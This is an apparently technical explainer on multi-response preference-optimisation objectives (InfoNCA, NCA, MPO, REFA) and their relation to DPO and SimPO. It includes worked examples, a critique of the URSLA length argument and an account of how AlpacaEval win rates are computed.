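$$\pi^*(y_i \mid x) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \prod_{j=1}^{K} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

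The product on the right is the same whichever response came from $\pi^*$. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was response $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ appears in every ratio and cancels, as it does in DPO. This leaves a softmax of the labeller's scores, meaning their exponentials rescaled to sum to one, which anyone with the scores can compute.

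The model in training supplies its own estimate of the same probability, a softmax of the implicit rewards $\hat r_i$, which are the same as DPO's:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which is lowest when $q$ equals $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log q_i$$

No response in the dataset comes from $\pi^*$, because nobody can sample from it. Chen and colleagues therefore use importance weighting. They draw all $K$ responses from the reference model, weight each by $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which equals $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and estimate $Z(x)$ from the $K$ scores. UltraFeedback's responses, however, came from 17 other models. In the ideal case this doesn't change the result, because the loss reaches its minimum for every set of responses when any two implicit rewards differ by $(r_i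 - r_j)/\alpha$. With limited data and a limited model, the choice of training responses can matter.

### DPO as a special case

With two responses, $r_1 > r_2$, the target for the better one is $\sigma((r_1 - r_2)/\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this goes to 1 and the target for the other response goes to 0. Only one term of the loss is left:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$$

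This is exactly the DPO loss, but the two derivations rest on different assumptions. DPO's assumes that a labeller's choice is random and follows the Bradley-Terry model, whereas InfoNCA's takes the scores themselves as the rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 9, 7, 5 and 3. Before training, the model is the same as the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every $q_i$ is 0.25. The gradient of the loss changes each implicit reward in proportion to $p_i - q_i$, so it pushes the reward up if the response's target $p_i$ is above 0.25 and down if it is below.

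| Score | Target, $\alpha = 4$ | First push | Target, $\alpha = 1$ | First push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.46 | +0.21 | 0.86 | +0.61 |
| 7 | 0.28 | +0.03 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.002 | −0.25 |

The second-best response has the same score in both cases, but it rises slightly at $\alpha = 4$, where it counts as a fairly good answer, and falls at $\alpha = 1$, where it is mainly a competitor of the best one. DPO with the best response and a random other would push those two by +0.5 and −0.5 and would not use the remaining two.

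These pushes apply to each response taken alone. The model uses the same parameters to compute all four responses' probabilities, so the actual change in any one probability also depends on the other three responses.

### What alpha and beta control

The reward temperature $\alpha$ sets how sharply the targets distinguish between the scores in the data. When $\alpha$ is very large, every target approaches 0.25 and the model has almost nothing to learn, while a very small $\alpha$ gives the whole target to the highest-scoring response.

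The coefficient $\beta$ works on the model and sets how far its probabilities must move to produce a given implicit reward. It also changes the ideal solution. Setting $\hat r_i - \hat r_j$ equal to $(r_i - r_j)/\alpha$ and solving for the model gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

Chen and colleagues' proof that InfoNCA converges to $\pi^*$ therefore applies unchanged only when $\beta$ is 1. For other values, the product $\alpha\beta$ replaces $\alpha$.

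Both constants default to 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a lead of half a point multiplies a response's target by $e^{50}$ relative to the next one, so the targets are effectively 1 for the best response and 0 for the rest, unless two scores tie for first place. In the example, the first pushes would be +0.75 for the best response and −0.25 for each of the others. With the default setting, InfoNCA therefore learns which response scored highest, but not by how much or how the other three ranked, so all it adds to DPO is more rejected responses.

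Chen and colleagues chose this value after searching over five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 3.33 and eight of $\beta$ from 0.0003 to 1. They tested the settings on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades each answer. The MT-Bench scores varied much less with $\alpha$ than with $\beta$, and small values of $\alpha$ tended to do better. This is surprising for a method designed to use the size of the score differences. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 scores used for training may be too noisy or may reflect different qualities from those the benchmarks measure.

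### Giving DPO all four responses

DPO can also use all four responses by training on several pairs of them. One method pairs the best response with each of the other three, and the other uses all six possible pairs.

With three pairs, the result is very close to InfoNCA at a small $\alpha$. Number the responses from best to worst and write $u_j = e^{\hat r_j - \hat r_1}$ for $j$ from 2 to 4. The two losses are

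$$\mathcal{L}_{3\,\text{pairs}} = \log\big[(1+u_2)(1+u_3)(1+u_4)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = \log\big[1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4\big]$$

They differ only in the products of the $u_j$, which become negligible once the best response has a clear lead. Their first updates also point in the same direction, since both raise the best response three times as strongly as they lower each of the others.

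With all six pairs, the second-best response wins two comparisons and loses one. The initial pushes, averaged over the pairs, are +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. These resemble InfoNCA's pushes at $\alpha = 4$, but they depend only on the ranking, so scores of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 3 would produce the same pushes.

Chen and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that neither construction has InfoNCA's guarantee of convergence to $\pi^*$. In the three-pair version, the problem is that the implied probabilities of each response being the best don't add up to 1. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025), which applies the same construction to recommender systems, multiplies the probabilities that the best item beats each of the others, as if the comparisons were independent. For four responses with equal rewards, this gives each response a probability of 1/8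 of beating the other three, for a total of only 1/2, whereas the softmax gives each response 1/4.

It is also hard to say which model a sum of DPO losses leads to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO has a single optimum for a given reference model and way of sampling responses, but that this optimum generally has no explicit formula.

However, the guarantee matters less at the default setting. When the targets are 1 and 0, the ideal models for InfoNCA and the three-pair version both put almost all their probability on the highest-scoring response. The six-pair version could have the same optimum as InfoNCA at any $\alpha$ if each pair had a target of $\sigma((r_i - r_j)/\alpha)$ instead of 1. The theoretical weakness therefore comes more from discarding the scores than from comparing two responses at a time.

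### Does the number of responses matter?

Chen and colleagues trained models with InfoNCA on two, three or four responses per prompt. They tested the models on MT-Bench, scored here out of 100, and on the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from the older model text-davinci-003.

| Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7 |
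| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4 |

MT-Bench scores rise with each added response, though most of the gain comes from the third. The trend on AlpacaEval is weak. The win rate falls by half a point with the third response and rises by 2.2 points with the fourth, a net gain of 1.7 points over two responses. Over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about one point. If the errors of the two win rates are independent, the net gain is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.4 points.

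The wider search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gave similar results. Models trained with four responses scored higher than those trained with two at the same divergence from the reference model, but the best models of each kind scored about the same.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. The additional rejected responses might help the model generalise, and a larger $K$ gives a more accurate estimate of $Z(x)$, which makes the objective less biased. The second explanation is doubtful for InfoNCA, because the ideal minimum of its practical loss is the same for any $K$ of two or more. A simpler possibility is that the gain comes from more training data. Every model trained for one pass through the prompts, so using four responses per prompt instead of two doubled the number of responses it learned from.

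Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found no benefit in a cleaner test, reported in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. Their loss, RPO-bwd, is the KL divergence between a softmax of the scores and a softmax of the implicit rewards. It differs from InfoNCA's loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. They sampled responses from the SFT model and scored them with a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the SFT model's, so a mismatch between the training and test criteria could not have hidden a gain.

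| Win rate over the SFT model, % | $K = 2$ | $K = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, prompts like those in training | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| 8B model, AlpacaEval prompts | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| 70B model, prompts like those in training | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| 70B model, AlpacaEval prompts | 80.9 | 81.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the 95% confidence intervals over three runs are as wide as ±1.5 points, so none of its differences is significant. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs. Using the scores of a pair didn't help either. On prompts like those in training, the smaller model reached 70.5% with DPO, which ignores the size of the scores, and 69.1% with RPO-bwd using two responses.

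Sun and colleagues also tracked MT-Bench during training, using a different judge from Chen and colleagues. The scores fluctuated so much that improvements clear from the reward model were hardly visible in them, which is a reason for caution about the MT-Bench trend as well. However, four responses from one SFT model probably differ less than four from a varied pool, so additional responses might help more in UltraFeedback than they did here.

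### NCA, the sister loss

Chen and colleagues derived a second loss, NCA, from a different classification problem. Instead of finding the one response in a set that came from $\pi^*$, the model classifies each response separately. Suppose that a response is equally likely to come from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

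NCA writes the model as $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r}$, with no partition function to rescale it. With this in place of $\pi^*$, the probability becomes $\sigma(\hat r)$. The loss for $K$ scored responses is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[\, p_i \log \sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-\hat r_i) \Big]$$

with the same targets $p_i$ as in InfoNCA. The first term raises a response's implicit reward, more strongly for high scores, and the second lowers all of them equally. At the start of training, the net push on a response is proportional to $p_i - 1/K$, so NCA's first step has the same direction as InfoNCA's.

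The losses diverge later because they have different minima. Adding the same constant to all four implicit rewards leaves InfoNCA's loss unchanged, since the constant cancels in the softmax. In NCA nothing cancels, and for a single set of responses the minimum lies at $\hat r_i = \log(K p_i)$. For the worked example this gives:

| Score | NCA's ideal $\hat r$, $\alpha = 4$ | NCA's ideal $\hat r$, $\alpha = 1$ |
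|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 0.10 | −0.76 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −2.76 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −4.76 |

InfoNCA's loss stays just as low if 10 is subtracted from each of these values, even though all four responses would then be less probable than under the reference model. InfoNCA constrains only the relative likelihood of the responses, whereas NCA constrains the absolute likelihood of each. If the best response falls below its starting probability, NCA pushes its probability up more strongly.

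NCA also has a version for preference pairs, with $K = 2$ and $\alpha$ close to zero:

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

TRL, a widely used training library, offers this version as an option, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. The loss for the chosen response is lowest when its implicit reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so training favours a limited increase in that response's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the increase is about a thousandfold, which is small for a response of several hundred tokens.

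### NCA and falling likelihood

The likelihood of chosen responses often falls in DPO training, and it can fall in InfoNCA training for the same reason. Chen and colleagues illustrate how InfoNCA differs from NCA with a model that has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The training data contain a single pair, in which A is better than B, so C and D never appear in training.

| | A (reward 10) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 7) | D (reward 0) | Average reward |
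|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5.85 |
| Outcome 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 |
| Outcome 3 | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 |

In all three outcomes, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 2.5 times its original value. The DPO loss is therefore 0.34 in each (with $\beta = 1$), even though the first outcome moves most of the probability to the worst response. The NCA loss is lowest, at 1.20, for the third outcome, which makes A more probable. It is 1.39 for both of the others, slightly higher than before training, and does not separate them because neither C nor D is in the data.

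In training, too, InfoNCA tended to make even the best response in each set less likely, and NCA had a weaker tendency to do so. Some InfoNCA models in the search, but no NCA models, also produced repetitive text and got very low MT-Bench scores. These failures occurred at random, and small changes to settings such as the learning rate removed them. With the same settings and four responses, however, NCA scored slightly lower than InfoNCA on MT-Bench (75.2 against 76.3).

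Later theoretical work agrees that DPO leaves absolute likelihoods undetermined, but does not always support the same solution. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to an oversimplified regulariser in the DPO loss. The complete regulariser fixes a baseline for unlabelled responses, such as C and D, which determines the absolute likelihoods of the others. Computing it exactly would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

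*C2-DPO* (2025) also finds that DPO-style losses leave the solution underspecified, and it adds constraints that stop the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from both collapsing. But its best models usually raised the probability of some responses outside the training data, and raising the chosen response's probability did not always help. In outcome 2 of the example, the average reward rises even though A becomes half as likely. Keeping the chosen response likely protects against outcome 1, but it can also rule out improvements like outcome 2.

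### Later multi-response objectives

Most recent objectives for several responses still measure them against another model. RPO-bwd keeps the frozen reference model, as InfoNCA does. So does the loss in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which learns from a complete ranking through the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response out of all $K$, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

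$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The first factor alone gives InfoNCA's loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The other factors add the order of the remaining responses, which InfoNCA ignores in that limit, but the loss still doesn't use the size of the score differences. For two responses, the loss is the same as DPO's. The robust version allows for errors in the ranking by including the ranking with the highest loss, which orders the responses from lowest to highest implicit reward.

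*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) is a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses throughout training and gives them soft targets, with a temperature that works much like $\alpha$. It builds these targets around the model as it was just before each update instead of a fixed reference model, so it limits the size of each update rather than the total distance from the starting model.

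*DimPO* (2026) uses an objective with several items, a margin and no reference model, but its purpose is to compress the vectors that a language model's attention mechanism compares with one another. It ranks those comparisons rather than responses to a prompt.

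## Can a method use several responses without a reference model?

Most objectives for several responses keep a reference model because they start from DPO's implicit reward. Replacing this reward with SimPO's length-normalised one removes the reference model from the formula. REFA makes this replacement in two losses, InfoNCA and MPO, an earlier method by the same two lead authors. It is harder to determine what kind of model the new losses produce and whether length normalisation causes its own problem.

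### MPO compares groups of responses

To use several responses at once, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, split them at their mean score. Responses above the mean form the chosen group $Y^+$, and the others form the rejected group $Y^-$. The MPO loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\hat r(y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\hat r(y)} + \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{\hat r(y)}}$$

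where $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward. If someone drew one response with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, the fraction would be the chance of drawing it from the chosen group. With one response in each group, the loss is DPO's. With only the best response in the chosen group, it is InfoNCA's loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The InfoNCA example had four responses with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. The mean score is 6, so MPO puts the first two in the chosen group. At the start of training, it pushes each of these up by 0.25 and each of the other two down by 0.25. InfoNCA at its default setting would push the second-best response down.

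However, MPO's threshold is relative. If the scores were 9, 9, 9 and 8, MPO would put the last response in the rejected group, although it is nearly as good as the others. The loss would keep falling as that response's share approached zero.

A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a multiple of $|S - \bar S|$ to each implicit reward, where $S$ is the response's score and $\bar S$ is the mean score. Responses with scores far from the mean then have more influence on the loss.

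Gupta and colleagues support using more responses with a theorem about attributes such as length. The theorem gives an upper bound of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ on the expected gap between the model's average for the attribute and the true average of acceptable responses, where $k$ is the number of chosen responses per prompt and $\sigma$ is the attribute's largest standard deviation for any prompt. But the proof assumes that training makes the model's average equal to that of the chosen responses. The MPO loss doesn't ensure this, because raising the probability of a single chosen response can be enough to lower the loss.

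The experiments are better evidence. Gupta and colleagues' MPO paper reports that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose as the number of responses increased from two to eight. More responses also mean more training data, but MPO also beat DPO at equal training time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With SimPO's reward in place of DPO's, MPO did better than SimPO on the Mistral and Llama chat models, so a reference-free loss for several responses can work in practice.

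### What removing the reference model does to InfoNCA

REFA-InfoNCA keeps InfoNCA's target, a softmax of the scores, but computes the model's side from its own probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}$$

The loss is lowest when $q_i$ equals the target $p_i$, so the model's relative probabilities for the $K$ responses must match the softmax of the scores. In InfoNCA with $\beta = 1$, they must match $p_i\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$ instead, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that the reference model prefers the worse responses in the example. With $\alpha = 4$, the two losses have these solutions:

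| Score | Reference model's share | InfoNCA's solution | REFA-InfoNCA's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 24% | 46% |
| 7 | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| 5 | 30% | 26% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 21% | 10% |

In the REFA paper, Gupta and colleagues call the reference model's influence a bias that stops the trained model from fully learning the preferences. But DPO and InfoNCA include this influence on purpose, and the InfoNCA column shows the exact optimum of the objective they share, restricted to these four responses.

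Tied scores show what the reference model contributes. If all four responses scored 7, each would have a target of 25%. InfoNCA would leave the model unchanged, because its implicit rewards all start at zero, which already gives each response 25%. REFA-InfoNCA would move the shares from 10, 20, 30 and 40% to 25% each, removing the model's existing preferences without any evidence against them. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same effect with two actions of equal length, to which a teacher model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When the comparisons favour neither action, the reference-free preference loss is minimised at 0.5 for each, while a loss with a reference model is minimised at that model's own probabilities.

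The softmax in REFA's loss covers only $K$ of the responses the model could write, so the loss determines the ratios of their probabilities but not their total probability. InfoNCA's loss also leaves the total undetermined. The REFA paper therefore overstates what its loss determines when it describes the solution as $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = p_i$.

Even these ratios are unrealistic for complete responses. The targets for the best and worst responses differ by a factor of 4.5, so their total log-probabilities would have to be within 1.5 of each other. The log-probabilities in the DPO example, −200 and −90, differ by 110, mainly because the responses have different lengths.

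Length normalisation makes the target attainable. If the softmax uses $\beta\bar\ell_i$, where $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token, the minimum lies at

$$\bar\ell_i - \bar\ell_j = \frac{r_i - r_j}{\alpha\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, the best response's average should exceed the worst's by 0.5. This resembles SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, except that the loss rises again if the difference becomes too large.

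### Is a graded target a flaw?

Gupta and colleagues object that a model at this optimum still gives probability to bad responses, such as 10% to the worst one in the example. They also argue that training pushes up the probability of every response with a target above zero, so it promotes bad responses and makes good ones compete with each other.

The second argument is based on each term of the loss separately. But for the whole loss, the REFA paper's own formula gives a gradient of $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ is the response's share and $q_i$ is its target. Training therefore pushes a bad response with a 25% share and a 10% target down, and would push it up only if its share were below its target.

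The first objection depends on $\alpha$. The worst response's target falls from 10% at $\alpha = 4$ to practically zero at InfoNCA's default of 0.01. At that default, REFA-InfoNCA compares the single best response with all the others. This is the same as REFA-1vsk, another of Gupta and colleagues' variants, apart from a factor that gives extra weight to the rejected group. A graded target is also reasonable when the scores are noisy or several responses are acceptable.

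It is unclear which target the experiments used. The REFA paper's formula multiplies the scores by $\alpha$, and the paper reports $\alpha = 0.01$ for models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With scores from 0 to 10, every target in the example would then lie between 0.24 and 0.26, and training would hardly distinguish good responses from bad ones. If the program instead divided by $\alpha$, as the code printed in the MPO paper does, the best response would have a target of about 1. Division is more plausible because REFA-InfoNCA clearly improved on the SFT models. In that case, the tested version didn't have the flaw that Gupta and colleagues describe.

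### REFA-Dynamic and its weighted form

REFA's main method, REFA-Dynamic, applies MPO's group comparison to SimPO's reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFA-Dynamic}} = -\log \frac{A}{A + \gamma B}, \qquad s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $A$ is the sum of $e^{s(y)}$ over the chosen group, and $B$ is the same sum over the rejected group. The factor $\gamma$ gives extra weight to the rejected group. With one response in each group, the loss becomes

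$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \log \gamma\big)$$

which is exactly SimPO's loss with a target margin of $\log \gamma$. Gupta and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 2 to 4, equivalent to margins of about 0.7 to 1.4, which lie between the two that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral.

W-REFA, the weighted form, adds $\beta\alpha(r_y - \bar r)$ to $s(y)$, where $r_y$ is the response's score and $\bar r$ is the mean score for the prompt. The table shows how the losses push each response's $s(y)$ for one set of average log-probabilities, with $\beta = 3$, $\gamma = 2$ and, for the weighted forms, $\beta\alpha = 0.5$. The last column uses absolute deviations from the mean, as W-MPO does.

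| Score | Average log-probability | REFA-Dynamic | W-REFA | With absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1.0 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| 7 | −0.9 | +0.38 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −0.51 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.28 |

REFA-Dynamic pushes the second-best response up more than the best one. The numerator in its loss is a sum, so the response that already contributes most to it gets the largest push. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as a collective uplift of the chosen group, but a model could also reduce the loss by raising one member of the group far above the rest.

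The weights in W-REFA correct the order of the two good responses. For rejected responses, they do the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues intend, which is for very poor responses to have more influence than slightly poor ones. Subtracting a constant from a poor response's $s(y)$ affects the loss as if the response were already improbable, so training pushes it down less. Absolute deviations avoid this problem, but the two papers don't use them consistently. The main text and code of the MPO paper use absolute deviations, while one of its appendices uses signed ones. An appendix to the REFA paper also allows squared deviations, which are never negative, and reports that they often worked best for REFA-Dynamic.

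The choice may have mattered little for the models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The reported settings for Mistral are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$. If these are correct, a response three points above the mean gets a weight of only $e^{0.09}$, or about 1.09.

REFA also saves computation by not running the reference model. In one comparison, REFA trained in 4 hours and 1 minute with peak memory of 71 GB per GPU, while MPO took 4 hours and 50 minutes and peaked at 79 GB. These savings are about the same as SimPO's over DPO.

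### The URSLA conjecture

Gupta and colleagues argue that length normalisation creates a new shortcut. They start from the URSLA conjecture ("Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion"), which says that for at least some coherent responses, the average negative log-probability per token falls as the response gets longer. Once the subject and style of a text are clear, its next words are easier to predict.

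A length-normalised loss falls when a rejected response's average log-probability falls. Under the conjecture, shorter responses have lower averages. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce the loss by cutting its bad answers short without learning what is wrong with them. They write the argument as a chain rule, where $\overline{LP}$ is the average negative log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial |y|} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \overline{LP}} \cdot \frac{\partial \overline{LP}}{\partial |y|} > 0$$

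Both factors are negative for a rejected response, so their product is positive and a shorter response gives a lower loss.

The premise that a model's average uncertainty per token falls as responses get longer is plausible. Gupta and colleagues found this trend in UltraFeedback responses for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues' positive rank correlation between length and average log-probability is consistent with it. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) tested the effect of context more directly, by varying how much preceding text a model saw before a block of 32 tokens. As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the model's uncertainty about the block fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token for books. The loss on the actual tokens also fell, so the model's predictions had improved as well as become more confident. However, most of this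 range is far longer than a chat answer.

### Can training shorten the rejected answers?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise when the training data are fixed. Training changes the model's parameters, but not the length of a rejected response in the dataset. The derivative with respect to $|y|$ compares two different texts, and gradient descent cannot turn one into the other.

Training could still change the length of the answers that the model later generates. An answer ends when the model generates the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the most direct route is through the probability of this token. Training text normally includes it at the end of each response, where it counts towards the average log-probability. The loss then affects it in two ways:

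- At the end of a rejected response, the loss makes the EOS token less probable, along with the response's other tokens. This discourages the model from stopping there.
- Earlier in the rejected response, the loss makes the next word less probable, and other tokens gain what it loses. The EOS token is one of them, but in the middle of a sentence its probability is close to zero, so it gains very little.

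Chosen responses have the opposite effects. Length normalisation gives each token in a short response more weight, so a short rejected response discourages early stopping more strongly than a long one. Whether answers become longer or shorter overall therefore depends on the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in the data, and can't be predicted from the conjecture alone.

The argument is stronger for iterative training, where the model generates new responses in each round, so the length of the rejected ones can change. Even then, to shorten only its bad answers, the model would have to distinguish them from good ones while generating them. A general tendency to stop early would shorten the good answers too.

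Apart from the plot of uncertainty against length, Gupta and colleagues offer mainly indirect evidence. They compare the lengths of answers from different methods and describe SimPO's as terse and REFA's as more balanced. But REFA includes a term that lengthens answers, so the difference doesn't show that length normalisation shortened SimPO's answers. It would be more direct to train a model with the normalised loss alone and check whether its low-scoring answers became shorter than the SFT model's.

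Other results suggest the opposite. SimPO led to longer answers than DPO in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base set-up. Li and colleagues designed LMPO partly to counter a tendency towards longer outputs that they think methods such as SimPO have not solved.

### Regularising the end-of-sequence token

Gupta and colleagues' remedy for the supposed shortcut is an additional term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{target}} = \lambda \sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } |y|)\,\max(0,\; T - |y|)$$

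$T$ is the length of the longest response to the prompt. The term lowers the probability of stopping at the end of every shorter response, and its effect grows with the difference in length.

The regulariser lowers the probability of the EOS token for chosen responses as well as rejected ones. Suppose the response with a score of 7 in the table has 100 tokens and the model gives the EOS token a probability of 0.8 at its end. REFA-Dynamic pushes the log-probability of each token up by 0.38 × 3 / 100, or about 0.012. With $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, the value used for Mistral-Base, and a longest response of 400 tokens, the regulariser pushes the EOS token down by $5 \times 10^{-5}$ × 0.8 × 300, which is also 0.012. The two pushes cancel, so the model no longer learns to stop where this good answer stops. For a rejected response, the main loss already lowers the probability of the EOS token,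 and the regulariser lowers it further.

As expected, answers on AlpacaEval 2 became longer as $\lambda$ increased, and a moderate value gave the best win rates. An appendix to the REFA paper gives another reason for encouraging longer answers, which is that people write short answers for training data while users often want long ones. This reason doesn't fit UltraFeedback well, because language models wrote its responses.

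The REFA paper also includes two regularisers for other purposes. One is $-\lambda \sum_y \log P_\theta(\text{EOS at } |y|)$, which makes the model more likely to stop where the training responses do. The other sets a budget of $b$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{budgeted}} = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{b-1} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } t) - \frac{1}{|y|-b}\sum_{t=b+1}^{|y|} P_\theta(\text{EOS at } t)\right)$$

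The first sum penalises stopping before the budget, and the second rewards stopping after it. With budgets of 128 to 512 tokens, the average answer length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved towards the budget as $\lambda$ increased. Enforcing the budget strictly lowered the win rate. With the larger budgets, the lengths sometimes clustered around two values, since some prompts need much shorter answers than others.

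These experiments show that a training loss can control answer length through the EOS token, but they give less support to the URSLA explanation. For Mistral-Base, moderate regularisation improved the length-controlled win rate while making answers longer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the regulariser that encourages stopping also improved this win rate at a moderate strength (about $\lambda = 0.1$), while making answers shorter. If the main problem were premature stopping, encouraging the model to stop should have made the results worse. A simpler explanation is that each model had a length that suited the benchmark, and tuning $\lambda$ brought its answers closer to that length. Independent tests that could distinguish between these explanations seem scarce.

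## How is an AlpacaEval win rate produced?

In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed comparison model. The judge's average preference for the model's answers is the raw win rate (WR). A regression then corrects this average for answer length to give the length-controlled win rate (LC), which is the main score in the comparisons of SimPO with DPO.

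### From one prompt to a raw win rate

The prompts come from five public collections: Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Vicuna, Koala and HH-RLHF. Most are simple instructions in English. The average prompt is about 165 characters long, according to EvalScope's *alpaca_eval*. One is a question about how the US states got their names.

The model under test answers this prompt, and the AlpacaEval toolkit pairs its answer with a stored one from the comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo (the version called gpt-4-1106-preview). The same version of GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, describes the remaining steps:

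1. The toolkit shows the judge the prompt and the two answers in random order, because LLM judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first. The prompt determines the random order, so the answers of all tested models to that prompt appear in the same position.
2. The judge replies with a single token that identifies the better answer.
3. The toolkit reads the probabilities that the judge assigned to the possible replies. If the judge gave the tested model's answer a probability of 0.3, the prompt contributes 0.3 to the score. Two identical answers count as 0.5.

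The preference is therefore a probability and not a vote. With $p_x$ for the preference on prompt $x$, the raw win rate is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{100}{805} \sum_{x} p_x$$

A raw win rate of 30% can come from a preference of 0.3 on every prompt, or from clear wins on 30% of the prompts and clear losses on the rest. The judge compares each pair of answers only once, in random order. A bias towards the first position can therefore still distort individual verdicts, but the random order keeps it from consistently favouring one model.

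The documentation includes a verdict on GPT-4's answer to the prompt about the US states, from a variant of the judge that explains its choices. The judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer outright, so GPT-4 scored 0 on this prompt. According to the explanation, GPT-4's answer was accurate but less comprehensive, while GPT-4 Turbo's benefited from bold headings and a wider range of examples.

### Why scores from AlpacaEval 1 and 2 are not comparable

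AlpacaEval 1, from 2023, had a much weaker comparison model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released in 2022. Its judge was GPT-4, which simply voted for one of the two answers. In January 2024 the project made GPT-4 Turbo both judge and comparison model, and replaced the vote with a probability. The same models score very differently on the two versions:

| | AlpacaEval 1, % | AlpacaEval 2 WR, % | AlpacaEval 2 LC, % |
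|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 23.6 | 38.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
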